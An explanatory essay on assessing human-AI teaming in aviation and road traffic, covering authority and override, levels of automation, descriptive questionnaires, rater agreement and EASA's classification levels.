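# Assessing human-AI teaming in safety-critical operations

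## What an assessment of human-AI teaming looks at

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system depend on each other to do one job. In aviation, rail and road traffic, the person is an operator, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, train dispatcher or driver. Many of these arrangements developed from supervised automation, in which a system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Mistakes can kill people, so regulators and researchers try to establish how the person and the AI system divide decisions and actions, and whether that division works in actual operations.

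One case in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) involves a tower controller at a single-runway airport who works with a prototype called the Intelligent Sequence Assistant. The software numbers each flight's electronic strip, the on-screen label for the aircraft, to show the order in which flights will use the runway. In this case, a British Airways flight comes in faster than expected, which leaves too short a gap for a KLM flight to take off as planned. The assistant moves the landing ahead of the take-off and displays the new order. The controller can ask for the reason. If the controller does nothing, the assistant implements the change after a short time.

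An assessment of this scene would examine who may decide the order, who may put it into effect, and whether the controller and the assistant pursue the same goals. It would also examine whether they work at the same time or in turns, and whether the assistant's share of the work changes within a shift or over years.

Authority needs the most explanation and is discussed separately below. Goal alignment is the degree to which human and machine would rank the available actions in the same order. The prototype optimises the use of the runway. The controller cares about that too, but might prefer a longer gap because a pilot sounds unsure of the taxiway. On a quiet morning the two rankings may agree for hours, but they are more likely to differ in an emergency, when priorities shift quickly. Alignment probably also depends a good deal on how the developers built the system. CORDIS, the EU's database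 of research projects, describes another assistant, TADA, whose developers use records of controllers' past work to anticipate their instructions. Such a system would probably resemble a controller in ordinary traffic, but less reliably in situations that rarely appear in the records.

Interaction in the tower is partly concurrent and partly turn-taking. The software recalculates while the controller works, but to change the order, one party proposes a change and the other replies or stays silent. Where both parties can move the same controls, researchers distinguish shared control, in which human and machine act on a task at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns, with a handover between them. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out the debate for cars.

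An assessment also looks at how the teaming changes over time. Controllers in the tower project said they would probably use the assistant in heavy traffic and work without it otherwise, partly to keep their own skills. Automation whose share of the work varies like this during operation is called adaptive automation. The software itself changes too, but more slowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service and goes through safety checks again with each new version, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, so nobody can approve every version in advance.

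### Authority, override and responsibility

Decision authority is the right to choose what will be done, and action authority is the right to carry it out. An override is the operator's power to stop or replace the machine's choice. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome. A driver in a car without driver aids has all four, which is perhaps why people refer to them all as "being in charge".

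Suppose the tower controller is on the radio with a third aircraft when the time for a veto runs out, and the assistant puts into effect the new order it has chosen for the aircraft. The controller formally had the final decision and could have overridden the assistant, but was too occupied to do so. If two aircraft then come too close, a person, not the assistant, will have to answer for it.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which covers AI in aircraft and related systems, accepts that AI may hold some control authority over specific flight functions, but says the AI itself is never accountable. It holds the designer and the maintainer accountable unless the law assigns the duty elsewhere. It also says that responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer as automation takes over work that people used to do.

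Operators can lose most of their authority to decide and act but still be held liable for the outcome. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors while society still regards them as responsible for the result. The 2025 aviation paper describes a similar legal bind, in which an operator who follows faulty advice may have to explain to a court why the fault was not obvious, and one who rejects sound advice may have to explain why they rejected it.

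The override is the feature most likely to work differently in practice than on paper. On a form, the answer to "Can the operator override the system?" is "yes" whether the operator has thirty seconds to veto an action and an explanation on the screen, or three seconds and no explanation.

### Levels of automation

The usual shorthand for who does what is a level of automation, a step on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic work. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined the best-known scale in 1978. In its familiar form it has ten steps:

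1. The computer gives no help; the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if the human asks.
9. It acts, and reports if its own program calls for a report.
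10. It decides and acts alone, and takes no account of the human.

The tower assistant is at level 6, so it carries out a proposal unless the controller vetoes it, whereas at level 5 it would need the controller's approval. This distinction is useful, but the level doesn't specify how long the controller has to veto a proposal or whether they have the information to judge it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the scale by applying it separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For example, an autopilot that holds the altitude a pilot has selected has a high level of automation for acting and a low level for deciding.

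A system for spotting debris on runways shows why the split matters. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) cites one that uses computer vision and reached an accuracy of about 94% at best. By the paper's counts, it found 1,566 objects, reported 134 that did not exist and missed 215 that did, so roughly one real object in eight went undetected. People keep full authority over the objects that appear on the screen, but if the camera has replaced inspection by eye, nobody is in a position to decide anything about the 215 it missed. An assessor using the ten-step scale might overlook this and conclude that people keep full authority, because the scale is mostly about decisions and actions, and a system that only detects debris would rank near the bottom.

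Even four numbers leave things out. The engineer David Kaber reviewed the whole approach, and EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports the criticism, among others, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Parasuraman and his co-authors offered their model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. But Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in realistic simulators of industrial process control, report that in twenty years of such work, models from human factors (the study of people at work with technology) were of little use in predicting how well people and machines performed. Their evidence comes from process control, so it does not settle whether the models can predict performance in air traffic control towers and cockpits, but it is a good reason to treat a level as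 a description of a design rather than a forecast of performance.

### What automation leaves to people

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation prepares people worst for these tasks.

Bainbridge argues that control skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be skilled at control. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. They also need situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and this takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel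 for the process, time that an operator responding to an alarm does not have.

Monitoring is also difficult. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. The worst case is a computer that makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough for them, since it is then unclear by what standard a human could check it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

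This argument draws on other people's studies and is mostly about process plants. A busy tower gives controllers more to watch than a display on which nothing happens, but the weakness she described also appears in air traffic control. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists monitoring for unexpected, improbable events first among controllers' vulnerabilities, and *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) still treats it as a central problem. People who monitor automation are often slow to notice that they need to step in, and then need more time to work out what state the system is in.

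The difficulty remains when the computer only advises and the human decides. Bainbridge cited a 1980 experiment in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A tower assistant adds work if the controller works out every sequence independently, but the controller's veto loses most of its value if they stop doing so.

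Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the point to the discipline. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger, and apply the term to the standard remedies of training, procedures, design and further automation.

### The dispute over "teammate"

People disagree about whether an AI system can be a "teammate", and regulators have taken different positions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "human-AI teaming" as the official name for the middle level of its classification. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reported that EASA expects such teaming this decade, whereas the FAA gives no dates for the adoption of AI.

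The case for the word "teaming" rests on what the machine would do. Van Droogenbroeck and her co-authors find no agreed definition of human-AI teaming, but they name three features that it needs: the effort is dynamic, the parties depend on each other, and they work towards a common goal. Supporters of the term add initiative and negotiation. A system that starts tasks unprompted, changes priorities and argues for another route differs in kind from an autopilot, which does what the pilot has set. Designers who describe such a system in terms made for tools may neglect what it and its operator need to tell each other.

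This case largely concerns future systems. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that, as of 2025, no civil aviation system shared tasks and negotiated in that way. Twenty practitioners from a European project on digital assistants met to list their difficulties, and one question they raised was whether they needed teaming at all or could treat the AI as just a tool.

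The FAA objects to describing AI as a teammate, more for safety reasons than philosophical ones. Under the principle "Avoid Personification", its roadmap treats AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a human. Calling AI a teammate suggests that it can answer for its share of the work, which obscures who is responsible. Pilots also need to know the modes and malfunctions of their equipment, and a system that resembles a colleague can lead them to expect a colleague's mistakes, when software fails in quite different ways. In the FAA's terms, an AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. The agency also avoids speaking of trust in AI.

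EASA and the FAA disagree about negotiation. EASA treats the ability to negotiate as the mark of the more advanced form of teaming, while the FAA wants pilots to understand that a system containing AI is not someone they can reason or negotiate with. Part of the disagreement is over the word, since a program can offer a second airport after a crew rejects the first, and people may or may not call that negotiation. The rest is empirical, and nobody seems to know yet whether crews work better or worse when they think of the system as a partner. The 2025 aviation paper cites an experiment in which people accepted fewer of an AI's solutions when the researchers presented it as a human, and performed better when they knew it was an AI. This is evidence against disguising an AI as a human, but weaker evidence against calling it a "teammate", because people can use that word for something they know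 to be a machine.

The paper's answer is that effectiveness matters and personification is unnecessary. The four questions also apply whatever the system is called. The FAA, for example, requires designers to specify which responsibilities belong to people and which requirements apply to the system. This is the question of authority in other terms. Drogoul and Palanque describe seven possible pairs of roles, in which control, authority and responsibility move step by step from the human to the system. "Partner and partner" is the middle pair. Before it, the human is a supervisor with an assistant or a user with a tool, and after it, the system supervises and the human assists. If a system described as a tool has begun to set the pace and hand out tasks, that is an important finding for an assessor.

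### Kinds of evidence

The answer to each of the four questions can differ between paper and operation, and the available methods vary in how close they come to operation. A questionnaire about a system's design records the arrangement that its designers intend. It can also show, with little effort, that two people on the same project disagree about who makes the final decision. Official classifications and checklists show what a regulator will accept and what proof it requires. In an expert review, specialists go through a prototype requirement by requirement and can catch gaps while the design is still easy to change, but they can only catch the gaps they think of.

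Rating scales answered by operators measure trust, mental workload and the sense of agency (the feeling of being in control), which data logs do not record, though operators can be mistaken about how much control they have. Simulations show what controllers and pilots do, and can stage a failure that most operators would never meet in a career, but participants know that they are in a study and may well expect trouble. Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate a single cause, for instance to test whether working in turns leads to better decisions than working simultaneously, or whether human and machine rank the same options alike. They usually require a simplified task, which is why Jamieson and Skraaning want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations.

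Accident investigations examine real operations and can reconstruct who held authority at a given second and whether an override was usable. Because they start from failures, they cannot show how often the same arrangement worked. Only records kept during service can show slow changes, such as whether operators in the second year still check what they checked in the first month.

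## Questionnaires that describe a collaboration

A descriptive questionnaire needs fewer resources than any other kind of assessment, since it takes only a form and someone who knows the system. The Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019) is a general-purpose example. It has 36 questions about any arrangement in which people work with an AI system, plus seven case studies in which an author answers them for one kind of product. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. An expert group of about 30 people from these backgrounds, which first met in November 2018, developed the questions.

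Eleven of the questions are about the collaboration, twelve about the situation around it, nine about the AI system and four about the human. They also cover topics well beyond safety, including privacy, consent and whether the user is a child.

The group called its questions "provocations" that should make developers and policymakers think harder about what they are building. It did not design the form for scoring, so there is no answer key or total. None of the seven cases comes from aviation or traffic management, and the nearest are autonomous vehicles and a medical scanner. Using the form to assess a control tower therefore goes beyond what the group said it could do. Still, eight of the questions overlap closely with the topics of authority, goals, timing and change.

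### What the questions can detect

Question 10 is whether the human or the AI contributes more to decisions, and which contributes more to actions. Separating the two is useful because it identifies a system that recommends everything and carries out nothing. But contributing to a decision is different from having the right to make it. The tower assistant described earlier might produce nearly every change to the runway sequence while the controller keeps the final say, so "the AI" and "the human" would both be truthful answers. The form also has no question about how long a person has to intervene or who is responsible for the outcome, although the Partnership lists responsibility for specific decisions among its concerns in the introduction.

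Question 11 asks the respondent to rate each party's agency as none, limited, moderate, high or full. The form does not define agency, and the case authors seem to have used different standards. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership, who wrote the case on virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, gave the user "full" agency because the user can switch the device off or get rid of it. By that standard, a driver who can switch off a car's automation also has full agency, yet the human in the autonomous-vehicle case is rated "moderate". The ratings are therefore informative within a single case at most, and it is unsafe to compare them across cases.

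Question 26, whether the system passively provides information or proactively anticipates the next step, is about initiative. The answer can identify software that acts unprompted, which an operator needs to know about. It is a poor guide to authority, because a collision warning is proactive but has no power over the aircraft, while a system that takes irreversible action on command is passive. The question also offers only two options, whereas *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on creative tools, used five: passive, semi-active, reactive, proactive and cooperative.

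Question 4 is whether the goals of the collaboration are clear, and question 7 is whether the human's goals and the AI's are aligned. The question about clarity is more productive. Leibowicz answered that the goals were "ostensibly clear" but that users might weigh several of them differently, which a designer can follow up. The answer on alignment was simply yes in the cases on virtual assistants, drawing tools and medical scans. Leibowicz's reason was that the AI hopes to help and the user hopes to get help, which is general enough to apply to almost any product.

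Two parties can share the goal of a safe flight and still disagree about whether to divert or hold, so a yes to the question of whether they share goals is little evidence of how they would rank the available actions. Asking the respondent to write the goals out helps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for describing human oversight. In its worked example for air traffic control, the goals are to keep people safe in the air and on the ground and to keep traffic flowing smoothly. Writing down both goals at least lets a reader see that they may conflict. Numerical tests are needed to find out whether the human and the machine would resolve the conflict in the same way.

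Question 8 is whether the collaboration happens once or repeatedly. This matters because repetition lets operators learn how a system behaves but also lets their skills fade. The answer depends on whose position the respondent takes. For example, a scan happens once for most patients but many times a day for the doctor. Question 9 is whether the two parties contribute in parallel or take turns. With the tower assistant, they do both. No question covers the handover between turns, when a driver or controller has to regain situation awareness.

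Question 1 concerns change over time, specifically whether the AI is fixed once deployed or evolves through updates or continual interaction. "Evolving" could mean either new versions of what the FAA calls "learned" AI or the continual change of "learning" AI, and an assessor would want to know which. The question also leaves out adaptive automation, where the division of work changes even if the software does not.

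### One form for two kinds of vehicle

In Kwon Choi, an engineer at Samsung, wrote the case on autonomous vehicles. He looked at the passenger and the car, and noted that the passenger might also be the driver, depending on the level of automation. According to his answers, the AI takes the lead but humans can intervene in decisions and actions. He rated the AI's agency as high and the human's as moderate. He said their goals are aligned "if safety is ensured", which he called a large contingency.

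These answers mix at least two arrangements. The table compares them with the answers one might give for a car whose driver must watch the road and for a driverless taxi.

| Question | Choi's answer | Car whose driver must watch the road | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the goals aligned? (7) | Yes, if safety is ensured | Often, but the driver may prefer a longer gap or another lane | Partly; the passenger wants to arrive, and the company also has a fleet to run |
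| Concurrent or in turns? (9) | Concurrent | Concurrent while the driver watches, then traded control if the driver takes over | In turns; the passenger names a destination and the car drives there |
| Who contributes more? (10) | The AI leads; humans can intervene | The car does most of the steering; the driver must intervene when it errs | The car, for everything except the destination |
| How much agency? (11) | AI high, human moderate | AI high; human high on paper, lower if attention has drifted | AI high, passenger limited |
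| Passive or proactive? (26) | Proactive | Proactive, with the driver as a check | Proactive, with no check inside the car |

The answer "moderate" fits neither person. The driver of a supervised car may brake or steer at any moment and has to be ready to, so the answer should be "high" on a form that records formal powers. The passenger of a driverless taxi picks the destination and can perhaps ask the car to pull over. An assessor who relied on "moderate" would look for the wrong hazards. In the supervised car, the hazard is an inattentive driver, as in past crashes of such cars. In the taxi, the passenger's attention hardly matters, and the assessor should find out who else can stop the car. Any company staff who advise the cars remotely may have more authority than anyone on board. They could be recorded only under question 12, on third parties, where Choi mentioned pedestrians and other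 passengers.

Choi's answer on goals, "yes, if safety is ensured", also shifts the subject to safety, which depends mostly on how well the car performs. Its software could rank every manoeuvre exactly as the driver would and still miss a lorry in poor light, or it could drive safely at a speed the driver finds absurd. The answer shows that Choi had doubts about safety, but not whose preferences prevail at a junction.

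The remedy is to settle which vehicle, person and phase of the journey the form describes before anyone fills it in. This can be difficult. Researchers who tested a different classification form for the OECD (2021) found it unclear where a system starts and ends, and could not tell whether an autonomous vehicle used as a public shuttle belonged under transport, public administration or recreation. They also noticed that the form had no question on whether a decision can be reversed. The Partnership's form has none either, and reversibility may matter more for an override than the grade for agency.

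### The scanner that works "concurrently"

The magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) case is about fastMRI, a project Facebook and the NYU School of Medicine launched in 2018. Its software builds an image from a fraction of the usual scan data and predicts the rest, which shortens the patient's time in the machine. A doctor then reads the image.

Bendert Zevenbergen of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy answered question 9 with "Concurrent", then wrote that the AI probably has to finish collecting and analysing the data before the doctor can interpret the results. For a single scan, that is turn-taking. The label fits better over a whole working day, when the software may process one patient's scan while the doctor reads another's, or if "concurrent" means that both parties contribute to one diagnosis. The question allows any of these readings, so two careful people could give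 different answers about the same facts.

The difference matters for safety because the doctor might correct the software partway through if the two worked in parallel. Since they take turns, the doctor sees only the finished picture, and if the software has smoothed away a lesion, nothing on the screen shows it. Zevenbergen gave the doctor "full" agency but added that this was arguable. The same difficulty arose with the runway debris detector.

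Other answers in the case show how a questionnaire can go wrong without anyone being careless or dishonest. Zevenbergen and Leibowicz were both describing work that other people do. Asked how predictable the AI system is, Zevenbergen replied "probably low", because otherwise there would be no need for scans. He seems to have been thinking of the patient's results rather than the software's behaviour. He called question 10 a little unclear, and he was unsure whether the system can communicate its confidence because he was not a doctor using it. Leibowicz likewise mentioned that she did not use a virtual assistant.

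More precise options would help with question 9. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, took a scheme from the psychology of human teams that distinguishes four kinds of interdependence:

- **Pooled:** each member contributes without interacting with the others.
- **Sequential:** one member must act before another can.
- **Reciprocal:** two members go back and forth.
- **Intensive:** all members work together as a unit.

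The scanner is clearly sequential. The tower assistant is probably reciprocal, but it becomes sequential in practice if the controller never objects, and only observation would reveal that.

Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by such features. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, a single AI advised a single person who made the final decision. They found no experiment with negotiation, because none had the human and the AI deliberately hold opposing views. This is a gap because much of the argument over the word "teammate" is about negotiation. Hughes did the coding alone, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have produced the same groups.

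The Partnership anticipated this trouble, writing that any two people may answer differently, that readers may disagree with the case authors, and that the form is meant to provoke such dialogue. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) takes a similar view of disagreement. Two researchers coded 22 interviews for signs of human and AI agency, and settled every difference by discussion instead of calculating how often they had agreed. They argued that discussing their differences was more valuable in exploratory work than an agreement statistic.

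Disagreement between respondents is useful in a design meeting. If the engineer and the chief controller disagree about who has the final say over a runway sequence, they should find out before the system goes live. But this requires someone to collect both answers, and each published case has a single author. It also helps to separate disagreement about the system from disagreement about the meaning of a word. In the scanner case, the word "concurrent" would have hidden the problem, but Zevenbergen's added sentence revealed it, so a form should probably require such explanations. A regulator comparing this year's form with last year's needs more than that, because a change from "moderate" to "high" might reflect a new design or just a new respondent.

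### Other schemes for describing who does what

Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, built a more systematic scheme, which they call a design space. They drew 17 candidate dimensions from the literature, discussed them with nine researchers, and ended with nine dimensions under three headings:

- **Agency:** who may make decisions (human, AI or both), and whether the designers fix this in advance or the parties settle it as they go.
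- **Interaction:** why each party interacts, how strongly one guides the other, what the guidance is about, and whether feedback is explicit or implicit.
- **Adaptation:** who learns, in what way, and what they learn.

The scheme's example of fixed allocation is a car that the human drives in the city and the AI drives on the motorway. The scheme also distinguishes three strengths of guidance, which the Partnership's form does not. Orienting guidance points out some options, directing guidance ranks them, and prescribing guidance offers only one. The tower assistant prescribes, so a controller who distrusts its sequence has no second-ranked sequence to fall back on. An assessor who records only that "the AI advises" could easily overlook this.

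The scheme also has a weakness, because it labels ignoring a suggestion "implicit" whether that rejects the suggestion or accepts it. In one of Holter and El-Assady's own examples, six AI agents help an analyst sort documents into topics, and an analyst who repeatedly ignores their suggestions is implicitly rejecting them. In the tower, ignoring a suggestion lets it take effect.

The scheme's account of adaptation has a similar gap. It rightly treats people as learners, whereas the Partnership's first question is about the AI alone. But the scheme includes only two ways to adapt, improving at the task and improving communication, so it doesn't cover people who lose skills, such as Bainbridge's operators, whose manual skills faded while they monitored.

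Holter and El-Assady also largely leave out time. The researchers they interviewed often proposed a dimension for when agency is decided, but the answer varied too much between tasks, so Holter and El-Assady left it for future work. Their three worked examples are all data analysis tools, where a late handover does little harm. They also acknowledge that applying a finer-grained version objectively would require specific definitions for every value. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns* later extended their account of agency to cover where control lies, whether it moves during use, and how large a piece of work it applies to.

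Drogoul and Palanque's GUSPATO model centres on responsibility. It has seven pairs of roles and is named after those the human can have: god, user, supervisor, partner, assistant, tool and object. A user works inside the interaction loop, reading what the system displays and triggering its functions. A supervisor is over the loop and monitors work delegated to the system. A partner may be outside the loop while the system performs a task, and either partner can delegate to the other and check the result. Drogoul and Palanque expected that only the first three arrangements would be available in aviation in the coming years.

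The model is easy to remember, and asking "Is the controller still the supervisor here?" would probably start a better discussion than asking for a grade of agency. But in the model, control, authority and responsibility shift together from one side to the other, and in the hard cases they are split between the two. In a supervised car, the software continuously controls the steering while the driver remains responsible. A driverless taxi is even harder to place, because its passenger resembles both a user, who tells a tool where to go, and an object, which the system carries. Two reasonable raters could put the taxi near opposite ends of the scale.

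*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) presents a newer scheme, also based on human roles, for AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks. As the agent's autonomy increases, the human's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable system may have to wait for permission. The tower controller, who can veto a change but need not approve it, seems to fall between approver and observer.

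### Whether independent raters agree

Disagreement over a label does more harm when the label determines the next step of the assessment. Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, sort systems into human-centric, symbiotic and AI-centric, then use a decision tree to choose measurements for each. If the label is wrong, the assessor may measure the wrong things. Fragiadakis and colleagues had not yet applied the framework in real settings, so it is unclear how often that would happen.

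The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but it can flatter a bad question. Suppose that two people rate 100 systems for goal alignment and each answers "yes" for 90 of them. If they chose independently, they would both say yes 81% of the time and both say no 1% of the time, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

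$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If the two raters agree on 90 systems, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) works through the same figures for a grading task. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If both raters always say yes, kappa is undefined, because answers that never vary don't show whether the raters can tell one system from another. The published answers to question 7 barely vary.

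Apparently no one has published a test in which several people independently filled in the Partnership's form for the same system. The closest large test used simpler forms. For *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) recruited 361 people online in the United States to read short descriptions of AI systems and classify them with one of four frameworks, which produced 1,831 classifications. She counted a classification as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level. With the best of the three short frameworks, respondents consistently classified the impact of five of the eight systems, but the autonomy of only two.

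Aiken concluded that descriptive labels for autonomy ("action", "decision", "perception") work better than "high", "medium" and "low". This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the framework with "high", "medium" and "low" also had longer definitions and an extra level for no autonomy. The benefit of a one-page summary of the levels is clearer, because Aiken tested the same framework with and without it, and consistency and accuracy were both higher with it.

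Clearer labels can also remove important distinctions. Under Aiken's definition, a system has action autonomy if, in normal operation, it takes in information, decides and acts without human involvement. A driverless taxi meets this definition, and so does a supervised car unless watching counts as involvement. For the tower assistant, it is similarly unclear whether staying silent counts as involvement.

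The threshold also affects which items people appear to classify well. In their early notes for the OECD, based on 114 classifications with the longest framework, the researchers included autonomy among these items because a majority had been right for all but two systems. In Aiken's final results, with more responses and the 65% threshold, respondents gave a consistent answer on autonomy for one of seven systems, and that answer differed from the experts'.

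There is little evidence that specialists do much better than these respondents, most of whom knew little about AI. Eleven US government staff who tried Aiken's short frameworks were consistent on 57% of the impact classifications and 29% of the autonomy classifications, though eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how much human agency various work tasks would need. Extra reviews had kept the ratings for each task close together, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters, was only 0.51. Researchers often treat about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

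High agreement is possible. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.93 among three raters who placed software developers' written answers on a five-level scale of acceptable AI autonomy. The scale probably helped because its boundaries have concrete meanings. The AI starts to act between the second and third levels, and starts to make decisions between the third and fourth. The raters also had an easier task than Aiken's respondents, because they were all interpreting the same written answers, while Aiken's respondents had to infer how a system behaves from a short description. The alpha of 0.93 shows that the raters interpreted the developers' answers in the same way, but not whether the developers behave as they wrote.

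People's descriptions of their own delegation can be a poor guide to what they do. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals work on a data-science assignment with an AI agent. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they remained during the task. How much they delegated was closely related to how much of the work they finished and how well they understood it. The sample was small and analysing employee data differs from controlling air traffic, but a controller's answer to question 11 could be wrong in the same way. An assessor can guard against this with little effort by having the designer and the operator fill in the form separately, then watching a shift to see whose answers match what happens.

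## Regulators' levels and official checklists

A design team can discuss differing answers to a questionnaire, but a regulator needs firmer categories because the category helps decide how much evidence a manufacturer must supply. EASA set out its categories for European aviation in Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024), non-binding guidance for systems that contain machine learning. EASA started with the four functions that Parasuraman and his co-authors separated, from acquiring information to acting, and added a scale for how much authority the operator keeps.

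### Five questions, seven levels

EASA's boundaries amount to five questions:

1. Does an operator interact with the system? If nobody does, and its output feeds no decision, the system is at Level 0.
2. Who takes the decision? At Level 1 the operator does. A 1A system improves the information the operator sees, and a 1B system proposes what to do.
3. Who carries the decision out? A system that does so automatically is at Level 2 or above.
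4. Can the operator override the system at any time? At Level 2, yes. At 3A the operator steps in only when an alert calls for it, and at 3B there is no operator.
5. How much authority has the operator released? None at 2A, some at 2B.

| Level | Example | Operator's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software that processes sensor data in the background | No operator |
| 1A, augmentation | A cockpit display that detects and points out other aircraft | Full |
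| 1B, assistance | An assistant that proposes the best diversion | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | An assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single pilot | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded | A fleet of drones whose supervisor can end a flight after an alert | Limited |
| 3B, non-supervised | A sector of airspace with no human controller | No operator |

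Level 0 was not in Issue 02, but EASA (2026) describes it in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The example for Level 0 comes from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), a personal blog's summary of EASA's latest draft. The other examples are EASA's own. The first and last levels in the table have no operator, so an assessor cannot answer the first question without also finding out whether the system decides anything.

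Issue 02 does not clearly separate Level 1 from Level 2A by who carries out the action. It says that at Level 1 the operator alone carries out the chosen action, and it classes automatic execution of an operator's decision as 2A. But a note in the same passage allows automatic execution at Level 1 and calls it irrelevant to the classification. EASA's example of 1B is a system that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends. If the system also retunes the radio once the pilot accepts, one passage supports 1B and another 2A. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which would make this system 2A.

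The tower assistant is probably also at 2A, because it puts a new sequence into effect automatically, the controller can stop it, and it does not redistribute tasks. EASA's table gives the operator of a 2A system full authority. But EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and the assistant can act without approval as long as the controller does not object. Read literally, that definition means the controller has already released some authority.

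Applicants must classify a system by its high-level task, such as descending the aircraft, because EASA worries that splitting the task into small functions would inflate the level. If several levels apply, the highest one counts. The classification covers only systems that contain machine learning, so a conventional autopilot used alongside an AI assistant does not affect the level, even though the pilot has to monitor both.

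The level is also separate from how much harm a failure could do. EASA grades potential harm on existing criticality scales, and uses both the grade and the level to decide which objectives an applicant must meet. In Issue 02, EASA said it would not at first accept machine learning in the most critical components.

### Can an assessor tell cooperation from collaboration?

At Level 2A, the system helps operators reach their own goal. The designers fix in advance who does what, and the system reports what it has decided or done. At Level 2B, the operator and the system work towards a shared goal, and they communicate to share situation awareness and reallocate tasks in real time. In one of EASA's examples, a pilot and an AI system manage a descent together. The system controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim and leaves the throttles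 alone.

The reallocation of tasks is the easiest of these criteria to observe, since a log can show who held each task at each moment. EASA distinguishes the allocation scheme (all the tasks the system could ever hold) from the allocation pattern (the tasks it holds now). The scheme is fixed at both levels, while the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. A change in the log therefore does not prove collaboration. For example, a system that manages only speed in the cruise but also flaps and thrust during the climb is still at 2A if its designers scheduled the switch. The assessor needs to compare the log with the design documents or stage a situation that the designers did not plan for.

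Communication is easy to record but harder to judge as evidence of collaboration, because a 2A system also has to give feedback. An exchange that changes the plan would be better evidence. For example, a pilot rejects a proposed airport because of the crosswind, and the system then looks for a runway that faces the wind. If the system only read out the next option on its list, it would be communicating without using what the pilot said.

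Situation awareness is harder to assess. EASA concedes that a machine does not have any, and calls the machine's picture of the aircraft, the surroundings and the operator a "situation representation". An assessor could pause a simulation, ask the pilot where the other traffic is and what will happen next, and compare the answers with the system's stored picture. But a match would not show that either picture is right. EASA also wants the shared picture to reflect the operator's, and the system to revise its own picture if the operator asks. A pilot who has misread the situation could therefore cause the system to replace a correct picture with a wrong one.

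The shared goal is the least observable criterion. A 2A system works toward the operator's goal and a 2B system toward one it shares with the operator, but the design file might describe either goal as "land safely and on time". The difference would show only when the operator and the system ranked the options differently, and then it matters which one gives way. Later in Issue 02, EASA also loosens the criterion by allowing collaborators to "work individually on a defined goal" instead.

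An assessor would therefore do best to start with reallocation and treat a claim of a shared goal as a statement of intent. Shared control does not fit the scheme, because EASA's rule allows either party to hold a task, "but not both at the same time". The descent example satisfies the rule by treating speed and attitude as separate tasks, but lowering the nose makes the aircraft speed up, so each party's work disturbs the other's.

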